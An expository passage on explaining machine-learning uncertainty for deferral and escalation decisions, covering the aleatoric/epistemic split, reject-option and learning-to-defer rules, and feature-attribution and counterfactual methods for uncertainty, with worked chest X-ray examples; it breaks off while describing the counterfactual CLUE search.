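# Explaining why a model is uncertain as a basis for deferral and escalation

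## What a model can do when it is unsure

An uncertainty explanation describes why a machine-learning model is unsure about a particular case, rather than how unsure it is. Researchers who build these explanations draw on two older fields: uncertainty quantification, which measures a model's uncertainty, and explainable AI, which explains a model's outputs. An unsure model does not have to answer, and these researchers hope the reason for its uncertainty might help a system or a person choose an alternative, such as asking for more information or handing the case to an expert.

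Suppose hospital software estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays, and its estimate for one patient is 0.5. The radiologist learns that the software favours neither answer, but not what to do about it. If the scan is blurry, she could order another. If the patient has a condition that was rare in the training data, she might set the estimate aside and rely on her own reading. If the scan is sharp but consistent with both answers, a second scan would not help, but a blood test might. She would also want to know whether the software is well calibrated, meaning that about half of the scans given an estimate of 0.5 do show pneumonia.

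### Splitting the uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is a number for how unsure a model is about one prediction. For a model that chooses between categories the usual score is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two answers, of probability p and 1 − p, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the result is in bits. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the most that two answers allow. It is about 0.47 bits at 0.9 or at 0.1, and zero when one answer has all the probability.

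Two different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same entropy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve the question about the word, while nothing can resolve the toss in advance. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coin, comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the word, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

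A single output of 0.5 fits either kind of uncertainty. To tell the two apart, researchers usually compare several models. They may train the same network several times from different random starting points, which gives a deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network repeatedly and switches off a random part of it each time. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat deep ensembles as the gold standard, although every added model requires more computation and the benefit levels off after about five.

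With several outputs for the same scan, the split takes three steps:

1. Average the models' probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute the entropy of each model's output separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

The reasoning behind the second step is that any single model has fixed parameters, so its output cannot reflect doubt about which parameters are right, and any entropy in that output comes from the case. The remainder from the third step equals the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is how much one would learn about the right parameters from hearing the true diagnosis.

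Each of three four-model ensembles has an average of 0.5, so the radiologist would see the same estimate every time.

| Probability of pneumonia from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

When all four models output 0.5, they agree that the scan supports neither answer. If two output 0.95 and two output 0.05, each model's entropy is only 0.29 bits, but half of them must be wrong. More training scans of this sort could show which half. Total entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. In an example from Gillis and Trappenberg, a team that uses total entropy to choose new examples to label wastes part of its effort on noisy inputs that can't improve the model further.

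The same split works for models that predict a quantity, with variance in place of entropy. If two models predict a hospital stay of 4 days and two predict 6, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. This is the sum of the average of the models' own variances, which is 1 and aleatoric, and the variance between their means, which is also 1 and epistemic.

These labels are less well established than the arithmetic. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention", and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes that entropy and mutual information are the right measures for it. One difficulty is that "more data" can mean more training examples or more facts about the present case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. For a language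 model, the missing fact is often a detail that the user left out but could supply, a problem called underspecification.

The source of a model's uncertainty may matter only when the model can do something other than answer. If it has to answer, it will give its best guess whatever the source, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. But they argue that real decisions often allow refusal, delay, or some action to reduce the uncertainty.

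### Abstention, deferral, clarification and escalation

Four alternatives recur in the literature. In abstention, the system gives no answer, so the X-ray software leaves the reading blank. Answering only when the model's confidence is high enough is called selective prediction. In deferral, the system passes the decision to a person, so the scan joins the radiologist's queue and her reading becomes the result. In clarification, the system keeps the task but first asks for missing information, such as the patient's earlier scans. In escalation, the person or system handling a case sends it to someone with more expertise or authority. For example, a junior doctor may take a scan to a chest specialist.

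Papers use these terms differently. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use "escalate" for any handover from a language model to a human, which is deferral in the sense above. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts clarifying questions as abstention. It studies agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and its categories already link the action to the cause. An agent should ask before committing itself if its instructions lack a necessary detail, but if its tools cannot do the job, it should acknowledge this while planning and abstain. For systems that decline to classify, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty, which roughly correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

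An agent that asks for clarification keeps control of the task, unlike one that defers, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They describe a rule by which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) use a cruder rule. The agent rates from 0 to 1 how far the goal fails to specify choices on which the user probably has a preference, and it must ask for clarification once the rating reaches a set threshold.

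### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the classic rule for abstention. An error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c. If the system answers, it should pick the most probable answer, and its expected loss is the probability that this answer is wrong. It should therefore abstain whenever that probability exceeds c, which is when the top probability falls below 1 − c.

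With two possible answers, this rule divides the probability scale into three regions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for abstaining, where the system answers yes above 0.8, answers no below 0.2 and abstains in between. Differences within a region don't affect the decision, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes. The 50/50 scan falls in the middle region for any penalty below 0.5, and it does so for all three ensembles in the table because the rule uses only the averaged probability. If a system can only answer or abstain at a fixed penalty, knowing why it is uncertain doesn't change which it should do.

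DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the price of deferral from the labour cost of a human decision and the cost of a wrong action. A system with accurate confidence estimates minimises the expected cost by handing over whenever its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If a human decision costs $10 and an error $40, the threshold is 75%. A model that overrates its accuracy by ten points will also act on cases where its real chance of being right is between 65% and 75%, which it should hand over.

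The researchers then tested when eight language models hand over a decision, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. For each case, the model received a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction would be, made its own prediction, and chose whether to act on it or hand the case over. Without any information about costs, GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases at an accuracy of about 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%. On the fitted line, two other models would still have handed over more than half at perfect accuracy. The right threshold depends on the costs, but a buyer who swaps one model for another could drastically change the human reviewers' workload without meaning to. After training in writing out the expected costs, one model chose correctly in all but one borderline case. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, its score fell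 to about 84% because it made up an accuracy of its own. Comparing costs was evidently easier to teach than estimating the chance of error.

### The learning-to-defer rule

In that study the human's own preference defined the right answer, so handing over a case could not lead to a mistake. Radiologists do make mistakes, and *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to account for this. It replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the loss the next decision-maker would incur on the case, and proved that the older set-up is the special case in which this loss is constant. In its example, a model reads unpigmented melanomas badly but a doctor reads them worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

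Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the general form, which allows for a fee. For each case, defer if

expected loss of the model > expected loss of the expert + cost of asking

A model may do better to defer the case it is less uncertain about. Suppose it has two X-rays to read, an error again counts as a loss of 1, and asking a radiologist adds a loss of 0.05. The first X-ray is blurry. The model has a 0.30 chance of error on it, and the radiologist, who sees the same blur, has a 0.35 chance. Asking her would bring the expected loss to 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40, which is higher than the model's 0.30, so the model keeps this X-ray. The second X-ray shows a rare disease that she knows well. The model's chance of error is 0.20 and hers is 0.05, so asking her lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.10, and the model defers to her.

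The expected loss over both films is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and no cut-off on the model's own uncertainty can match it. A cut-off of 0.25 sends the blurry film to the radiologist and keeps the other, for a loss of 0.60. A lower cut-off sends both films and a higher one sends neither, and either way the loss is 0.50. Lin and colleagues make the general point that the optimal system "does not defer wherever model uncertainty is highest".

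The uncertainty score contains no information about the expert. A system can estimate the expert's error from past decisions, but only within limits. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the component that routes cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the human is better and where the model is. That calibration becomes unattainable when the human relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned from treating a patient for years.

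The fee can also vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026), the experts have limited capacity, so the fee depends on the state of the queue. If a backlog raised it from 0.05 to 0.16, the total cost of sending the rare-disease film to the radiologist would be 0.21, and the film would stay with the model. An expert with a high error rate can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be worth the fee only after the bias is subtracted.

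Explanations could improve both the choice of whom to send a case to and the expert's performance after the handover. They could help with the choice because the cause of the model's doubt may carry information about the expert's chance of error. In the example, blur hampers both the model and the expert, while rarity hampers only the model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) analyses a system that can send advice along with a case, and shows that an expert who was not worth asking can become the best choice if the advice lowers the expected error enough. Suppose that a note on which part of the blurry film is unreliable cut the radiologist's chance of error from 0.35 to 0.15, at no extra cost. Asking her would then cost 0.20 against the model's 0.30, so the film should go to her. In this theory, advice can never raise the lowest achievable cost, because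 the system may always withhold it. That guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which accounts for how each expert's error changes with each kind of advice. Whether explanations of uncertainty lower anyone's error still has to be tested.

### Explaining doubt and explaining an answer

Most work in explainable AI produces prediction explanations, accounts of why a model gave its answer. An uncertainty explanation is an account of why the model is unsure. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) defines it as a mapping that assigns to each input feature the amount of uncertainty that feature contributes. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adds that the uncertainty being explained may be the total, the aleatoric part or the epistemic part. Other methods use human-readable concepts or conflicting pieces of evidence instead of input features.

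The two kinds of explanation can even give the same feature opposite signs. Suppose a shadow on the scan raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.1 to 0.5, and a fever noted in the patient's record then raises it to 0.9. In a prediction explanation, the shadow and the fever each count for +0.4. In an uncertainty explanation, the shadow adds 0.53 bits of entropy and the fever removes 0.53 bits. A radiologist who read the prediction explanation as a list of reasons for doubt would wrongly conclude that the fever made the model less certain.

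Uncertainty about an explanation concerns how far to trust the reasons given for an answer, which is a separate subject from the reasons for doubting the answer itself. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress*, studied noisy measurements, which make the explanation of a prediction noisy as well. In their wine-rating example, an error margin of one percentage point in the alcohol reading makes it uncertain how much alcohol contributed to the score. Showing people this uncertainty helped them understand the system, but only a moderate shift of credit from alcohol to features with more reliable readings improved their decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises the related and still open question of whether an explanation should be a range of values, since training could have produced a slightly different model.

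Explanations of uncertainty are much the younger enterprise, and Gillis and Trappenberg still describe them as a largely open direction.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using these explanations in deferral and escalation needs all of the following to be true.

1. The uncertainty score is higher where the model errs.
2. The explanation names what drives the score.
3. Different causes of uncertainty call for different actions.
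4. People understand the explanation.
5. People then decide better than they would with the score alone.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Four models that all output 0.95 for a healthy patient have an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the most dangerous mistakes may involve hardly any uncertainty to explain. The second premise concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what drives the output or the score. If the explanation attributes the uncertainty to blur when the true cause is unusual anatomy, the radiologist orders a second scan and the model outputs 0.5 again.

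The third premise is the least obvious. If a clinic sends every doubtful scan to the same radiologist, the cause of the doubt doesn't affect where the scan goes. The premise is more plausible when several actions are available. Lin and colleagues support it by arguing that two runs of an agent can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would fix one and nothing would fix the other. A score that measures only the risk of failure cannot distinguish these runs, but that doesn't show that an explanation can.

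The comparison in the fifth premise is deliberately strict because a person with an uncertainty score already has some information. An explanation that is better than no information may still add nothing to the score. Better information also does not reliably produce better decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two user studies of AI confidence scores. In one, people tended to do better with scores that were skewed towards over- or underconfidence. In the other, the scores helped, but calibration made no difference to how much.

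How many of the premises matter depends on who uses the explanation. If the system itself uses it to choose whether to answer, abstain, ask or defer, no human needs to understand it, so only the first three premises matter. The right test is then whether routing cases by the cause of uncertainty leads to lower loss than routing them by an uncertainty score.

An explanation of the model's uncertainty can also go to the person who receives a deferred case. The decision to defer has already been made, so the explanation can help only by improving that person's reading of the scan. Without it, they may know only that the AI has passed the case on. An explanation that directs attention to the doubtful part of the scan might save time, but it might also draw attention away from everything else.

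The person who sees the AI's answer must decide whether to accept it or check it. The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. Explaining why the model is uncertain could prompt the person to check when they should, but it could also reassure them. For example, a radiologist may be quicker to accept the software's reading of the rest of a film if told that only a blurry corner raised its uncertainty.

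## Attributing uncertainty to input features

Most methods for explaining uncertainty use feature attribution, which divides a number produced by a model among the model's inputs. Researchers developed it to explain predictions. If a linear model adds 0.05 days to a predicted hospital stay for each year of age, age contributes one more day to a 70-year-old's prediction than to a 50-year-old's. Nonlinear models need more elaborate methods, but these also give each feature a positive or negative share, and in many of them the shares sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

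Methods for attributing a model's prediction to input features often give poor or even empty explanations when applied unchanged to an uncertainty score, even though the score is also a number. The reasons for this influenced the design of newer methods.

### Why prediction methods fall short

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, which take random values between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so an explanation of the prediction attributes it entirely to X. But Z determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction, which is nearly exact when Z is 0.01 and little better than a guess when Z is 0.9. A developer who dropped Z as irrelevant would lose the only feature that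 shows when to trust the model.

Uncertainty is harder to attribute in image classifiers because many attribution methods explain the score of a single class. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that these methods assume a confident prediction and often fail on images that the model gets wrong with high uncertainty. For the 50/50 chest X-ray, a map of the pixels that favour pneumonia would leave out the evidence against it.

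An early alternative was to take the gradient of the uncertainty itself. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) measured how quickly the aleatoric and epistemic parts change with each feature. It recommended carefully monitoring features that strongly affect the epistemic part, to keep them in the range where the model is confident.

However, a gradient describes the effect of a small change in a feature, not how much the feature contributes to the current level of uncertainty. The entropy of the 50/50 scan is at its peak, where the slope is zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel.

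### The covariance of an ensemble's explanations

If the uncertainty score is the variance of an ensemble's predictions, it depends on squared deviations, so features contribute in pairs as well as alone. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, deal with this by explaining each model's prediction separately and then comparing the explanations. Their method has three steps:

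1. For each model, divide the prediction among the features, using an ordinary attribution method whose shares sum to the prediction.
2. For each feature, compute the variance of its share across the models.
3. For each pair of features, compute the covariance of their shares. This is positive if both shares tend to be high in the same models, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

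The results form a square table called the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Its entries sum exactly to the variance of the predictions. For two features with shares a₁ and a₂, this is the standard rule for the variance of a sum:

Var(a₁ + a₂) = Var(a₁) + Var(a₂) + 2 Cov(a₁, a₂)

Suppose that three models predict a patient's hospital stay from age and the number of earlier admissions, with these shares in days:

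| Model | Share of age | Share of admissions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Every prediction is 4 days, so the variance is zero. The share of age has a mean of 2 and deviations of −1, 0 and 1, which gives it a variance of 2/3, and the share of admissions has the same variance. The products of the paired deviations are −1, 0 and −1, so the covariance is −2/3. The covariance counts twice, so the total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 0. The models differ in how much each feature contributes but predict the same stay. This can happen when two features rise and fall together in the training data, because a model can then give more weight to one and less to the other with little effect on its predictions.

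This kind of matrix is hard to read when there are more than a few features, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one number per feature. One keeps only the diagonal, which in the example assigns 2/3 to age and 2/3 to admissions even though the predictions have zero variance. Acting on these numbers could increase the uncertainty. If the hospital fixed the share of age at 2 days in every model, the predictions would become 5, 4 and 3, and their variance would rise from zero to 2/3.

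The other summary adds each feature's covariances with all other features to its variance. Here that gives zero for both features, which is correct. The diagonal can also be too small. If both features had shares of 1, 2 and 3, the predictions would be 2, 4 and 6, with a variance of 8/3, but the diagonal entries would add up to only half of that.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* nevertheless defines an uncertainty attribution as the diagonal alone. The diagonal measures how uncertain each feature's share is, and *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) derives the same quantity for that purpose. It shows that in a linear model with uncertain weights, the variance of a feature's share is the variance of its weight times the squared distance between the feature's value and its baseline. These variances describe uncertainty about the explanation,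 and they add up to the variance of the prediction only if the covariances sum to zero.

Yet the diagonal did better than the summary that includes covariances in a test on seven regression datasets. Bley and colleagues removed features in order of their assigned uncertainty and scored how quickly the variance fell, where lower is better. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network one layer at a time, the diagonal averaged 0.269. The summary with covariances averaged 0.284, and plain relevance propagation applied to the variance averaged 0.288. Most of the diagonal's gain over plain propagation therefore came from leaving the covariances out.

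The researchers suggest that covariances may be informative only near the original input and become unreliable as more features change. The hospital example fits this explanation. For a patient whose admissions counted twice as much in every model, the predictions would be 7, 6 and 5, revealing the hidden disagreement. But the test used only the 100 most uncertain examples from each dataset, so it was very unlikely to include cases where large disagreements cancel out. Anyone using the diagonal can guard against such cases by checking whether its entries sum to roughly the actual variance.

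The method needs an ensemble, or one network with Monte Carlo dropout. Each model has to be explained separately, so explaining ten models takes about ten times the compute of explaining one. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* warns against attribution methods that rely on random sampling. Two runs on the same model give different shares, and this noise would look like disagreement between models. The method also covers only the variance between the models' predictions, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

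Attributing uncertainty to input features can help identify what the training data lack. Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, after removing every picture of a person wearing eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed pictures and selected the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell the most. For the original ensemble, the explanations attributed much of the uncertainty in these images to the eyeglasses, and fine-tuning greatly reduced that share. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. When they repeated the experiment with hats, accuracy rose from 98% to 98.3%.

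This is good evidence that the method can locate a gap, but weaker evidence that the explanation improved the model. The researchers already knew which pictures were missing, and the accuracy gain came from adding them. A developer who didn't know would have to notice the eyeglasses in the heat maps, collect suitable pictures and retrain.

In another case, the main finding came from the covariances. The researchers trained ten networks to forecast German electricity prices and examined three days in February 2020 when the forecasts were very uncertain and a storm produced exceptional amounts of wind power. Around midnight, the matrix showed strong interactions between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that the uncertainty depended on the difference between demand and renewable supply, which determines how much fossil generation the grid needs. Over the whole month,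 uncertainty tended to be high when that difference was low. The diagonal entries alone would have shown production and demand as separate sources of uncertainty, without the connection between them.

### Dividing up entropy with Shapley values

Watson and colleagues start from Shapley values, a 1953 rule for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. In explainable AI, the players are features and the payoff is normally the prediction. Each feature's share is the average change in the payoff when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Watson and colleagues replace the prediction with entropy, so a negative share means that the feature reduced the uncertainty.

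Suppose feature 1 is a patient's current chest X-ray and feature 2 is last year's. The entropy of the diagnosis is 1 bit with neither X-ray, 0.5 bits with only the current one, 1 bit with only the old one, and 0.2 bits with both.

| Order | Change from the current scan | Change from the old scan |
|---|---|---|
| Current scan, then old scan | 1.0 to 0.5, or −0.5 | 0.5 to 0.2, or −0.3 |
| Old scan, then current scan | 1.0 to 0.2, or −0.8 | 1.0 to 1.0, or 0 |
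| Average | −0.65 | −0.15 |

The shares sum to −0.8 bits, the full drop from 1 to 0.2. The old scan is useless alone, but alongside a new scan it helps the radiologist see what has changed. Its share of −0.15 averages these two situations, so it doesn't show that a clinic should fetch the old scan only if it also has a new one.

The attributions depend heavily on what "without a feature" means. The table uses the entropy of the diagnosis given only the known features. Watson and colleagues also define a second version, which fills in the missing features with plausible values, computes the entropy of the full model's output for each set of values, and averages these entropies. They use this version in all their experiments. It is easier to compute because it needs only the full model, whereas the first version needs a separate probability distribution for every subset of features.

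The two versions can disagree. Suppose a blood test always settles the diagnosis and comes back positive for half of all patients. The diagnosis has 1 bit of uncertainty without the result and 0 bits with it, so the test's share is −1 in the first version. In the second version its share is 0, because the full model is certain whichever result one fills in. The first version measures how much knowing a feature changed the model's uncertainty about this patient, while the second measures how much the feature's value made the model more or less uncertain about this patient than about the average patient. The first is more useful for choosing which test to order, and the second for explaining why one case is unusually uncertain.

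Both versions work with any model that produces an uncertainty score. They don't require gradients or correct labels, but they do require a sample of data, or a model of the data, to fill in missing features. With an ensemble or dropout, a user can attribute the aleatoric and epistemic parts to input features separately, which could help the radiologist tell a blurry corner from unusual anatomy.

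The main computational difficulty is the number of subsets, which doubles with every added feature. At 40 features, each Shapley value involves more than 500 billion subsets. The smallest and largest subsets have the most weight, so sampling just over 0.1% of all subsets can cover half the total weight, but covering 90% takes more than half of them. Even when the features are independent, the exact calculation is #P-hard for many common kinds of model, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

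Watson and colleagues tested whether the shares reveal a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, using four public datasets on breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar. They trained a model with 50 decision trees on 80% of each dataset, then added a little random noise to one feature in the remaining 20%. In all four, the altered feature received large positive or negative shares, although its values rarely fell outside the range in the training data. A hospital could use such a result to trace a sudden rise in uncertainty to one faulty instrument. Real shifts often affect many related features at once, which would make the source harder to isolate.

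The feature selection experiment used simulated data with ten features. The first five determined only the variance of the outcome, and the last five only its mean. The researchers trained a model on 2,000 examples and computed Shapley values for 1,000 others. The values for the first five features clustered around zero when explaining the predicted mean, as did those for the last five when explaining the predicted variance. The method thus distinguished the features that affect the prediction from those that affect its uncertainty. A companion procedure gives a range that should contain a feature's Shapley value in at least 90% of new cases, and it achieved this for all ten features.

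The researchers then increased the training set to 5,000 examples and deleted up to half of the values at random, to test whether the method could still rank the features that drive the variance above the others. With half the values missing, the area under the curve was 0.682, meaning that a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Watson and colleagues present this as a way to decide which missing values to collect. But they ranked features with the second version of the method, which would give the decisive blood test a share of zero and place it last. The experiment shows that the ranking can find features that control the noise in an outcome, but these are not always the features whose values would reduce the uncertainty most.

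Filling in missing features can also make an explanation unfaithful, because an ordinary network isn't trained on partial inputs. A common solution is to train a second network to imitate the first on partial inputs, but the explanation then describes the second network. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for game-playing agents by training a single network with random parts of its input hidden, and using it both to choose moves and to explain them. The paper divides the variance of the agent's final result into an observational part, which comes from hiding features, and an inherent part, which remains when the agent sees everything, for example because the opponent plays at random.

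The two parts give different reasons for confidence. One feature may show how good a move is, while another shows that the game is nearly decided and little can still go wrong. Noughts and crosses is small enough to compute exact Shapley values, and the network's estimates had rank correlations with them of 0.42 to 0.85 across the two parts. These correlations were higher than those for the imitation approach, but 0.42 is low enough that the method could easily name the wrong square. The method doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty, so it could not show that an agent was unsure because it had never encountered a similar position.

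### Several outputs that depend on each other

A forecast often has several outputs, such as the number of beds a hospital will need today and tomorrow. Suppose each day's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the error in the two-day total has a variance of 2. If a flu outbreak gives them a correlation of 0.92, that variance rises to 3.84. Each day's variance is still 1, so a method that explains the days separately attributes none of the uncertainty to the outbreak.

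Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, close this gap by dividing up the entropy at three levels:

- The marginal level explains each output alone.
- The sequential level explains the uncertainty that remains in each output once the earlier outputs are known.
- The joint level explains all the outputs together.

A feature's sequential shares always sum to its joint share, so they show where in the forecast its effect arises. Subtracting the joint share from the sum of the marginal shares gives a fourth quantity, the cross-component share, which measures how much the feature strengthens or weakens the dependence between outputs.

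In the hospital example, with normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.92 lowers the joint entropy by about 1.35 bits. If outbreaks are rare enough that the two days' errors are close to independent on average, the outbreak's marginal share is about zero on both days. Its sequential share is zero for today and −1.35 for tomorrow, because today's error now makes tomorrow's much easier to predict. The joint share is −1.35 and the cross-component share is +1.35. A manager who has to cover the two-day total faces nearly twice the variance, so the cross-component share is the important number for that manager, and the negative joint share could misleadingly suggest that the outbreak made planning safer.

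Koenen and colleagues tested the hierarchy on a simulated forecast with four outputs and four features. A feature that changed only the correlation received zero attribution at the marginal level but the largest negative share at the sequential level. Another feature, which changed only the mean, correctly received zero at every level. In a forecast of bicycle rentals over eight parts of a weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the joint uncertainty while strongly increasing the dependence between the parts.

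They also compared two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos, over 100 forecasts each. The average errors were almost the same (0.127 and 0.13), but the cross-component shares made up much more of the total for Chronos. Choosing between the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropy gave similar results for DeepAR but quite different ones for Chronos.

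The hierarchy requires a model that provides a joint distribution over its outputs, or at least samples from that distribution. It uses the second version of the entropy calculation, so every share is relative to the average case. The number of subsets again doubles with each added feature. The hierarchy separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty only if the model's output does.

### Adding up gradients along a path

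Images have too many pixels for most Shapley calculations, and gradients take much less computation. The slope of the entropy is flat at its peak, but this is a problem only if one relies on the gradient at that point. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) instead adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. When the path is a straight line, this is called integrated gradients. Each pixel's share is the sum of its effects on the entropy along the path, and the shares add up to the difference in entropy between the two images.

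Suppose a clean version of the 50/50 scan would have a probability of 0.9. Blur lowers this by 0.3 and an overlapping rib by 0.1. The entropy rises by 0.53 bits, from 0.47 to 1. If the path adds both flaws gradually and in proportion, blur accounts for three quarters of the change at every point, so its share is 0.40 bits and the rib's is 0.13. The gradient is still zero at the end of the path, but most of the rise happens before that.

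The attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline and path. Many users start from an all-black image, which causes three problems. A pixel that is black in the actual image never changes along the path, so its share of the uncertainty is zero even if its darkness is the cause. The model's entropy may also be high on the black image. If it is 0.9 there and 1.0 on the actual image, the shares account for only 0.1 of the final entropy. Finally, the half-faded images on a straight path resemble nothing in the training data, and the gradients there add noise.

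Perez and colleagues start from an image that resembles the actual one and belongs to the same predicted class, but about which the model is almost certain. They find it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. The path from the starting image to the actual one runs through these lists, so the images along it stay realistic. Because the entropy is close to zero at the start, the input features' shares add up to almost all of the uncertainty about the actual image.

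On a classifier that detects smiles, blurring up to 5% of the pixels in the order given by this method removed 32% of the entropy. Ordinary integrated gradients removed 8%, and a straight path from the better baseline removed 18%. For handwritten digits, this method and the straight path both removed about 87%, so the more elaborate path seems worthwhile only for complex images.

A radiologist could use the resulting map to decide which part of the film a second exposure needs to show clearly. But the method needs access to the model's gradients and a generative model of the images, and it has to solve two optimisation problems for each new image. Bley and colleagues warn that, in a related method, biases in the generative model can carry over into the explanation. For example, if an autoencoder trained on healthy chests always rebuilt a rare anatomy as a common one, the map would mark the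 rare anatomy as the flaw.

Wang and colleagues avoid the generative model by tracing the uncertainty score back through an ensemble in a single pass. Entropy is a sum with one term for each class, and their method passes these terms back to the network's raw class scores, then distributes them over the pixels. It can explain total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Its speed makes it more practical for a live system than solving optimisation problems for every image. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* describes another method that needs little computation, in which each feature's share of the uncertainty comes from the error a network makes when reconstructing that feature.

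Wang and colleagues made every share positive because they reasoned that the map should show flaws in the input. The map therefore cannot mark evidence that made the model more certain, as the fever did in the pneumonia example. They also rescale the shares at each stage so that none vanishes and the total always equals the uncertainty score. The rescaling has adjustable settings that change how the uncertainty is spread over the pixels. Since the total is correct under any settings, it is no evidence that the map marks the right pixels.

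## What would have to change for the model to be sure

Feature attribution divides up the uncertainty about an input, while a counterfactual explanation of uncertainty describes a similar input that the model would be sure about. For a blurry chest X-ray, that might be the same film with a sharp lower corner. Researchers first used counterfactual explanations for predictions. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $45,000 instead of $30,000.

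Counterfactuals can also show what is missing from an image. For example, a counterfactual can add the stroke that would turn an ambiguous digit into a clear 9, whereas an attribution map can only assign importance to what is already there.

### How counterfactual CLUE works

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or counterfactual CLUE. An unrelated 2025 method with the same acronym explains a language model's uncertainty in terms of conflicts in the evidence.

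To lower the entropy, Counterfactual CLUE searches only among inputs that a generative model can produce. When the researchers instead changed the pixels of a handwritten digit directly, the entropy fell, but the result looked like noise. Such an image exposes a weakness in the classifier but doesn't explain its uncertainty. The generative model is a variational autoencoder, as in the method of Perez and colleagues. It rebuilds inputs from short lists of numbers, which make up its latent space. Because the autoencoder learned from real data, most of these lists should produce realistic inputs.

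The search has five steps:

1. Encode the uncertain input x₀ as a list of numbers, z.
2. Decode z into an input x and compute the model's uncertainty about x.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between x and x₀.
4. Adjust z slightly to lower this sum, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the sum has almost stopped falling, or after 35 rounds. Decode the final z and show the user how the result differs from x₀.

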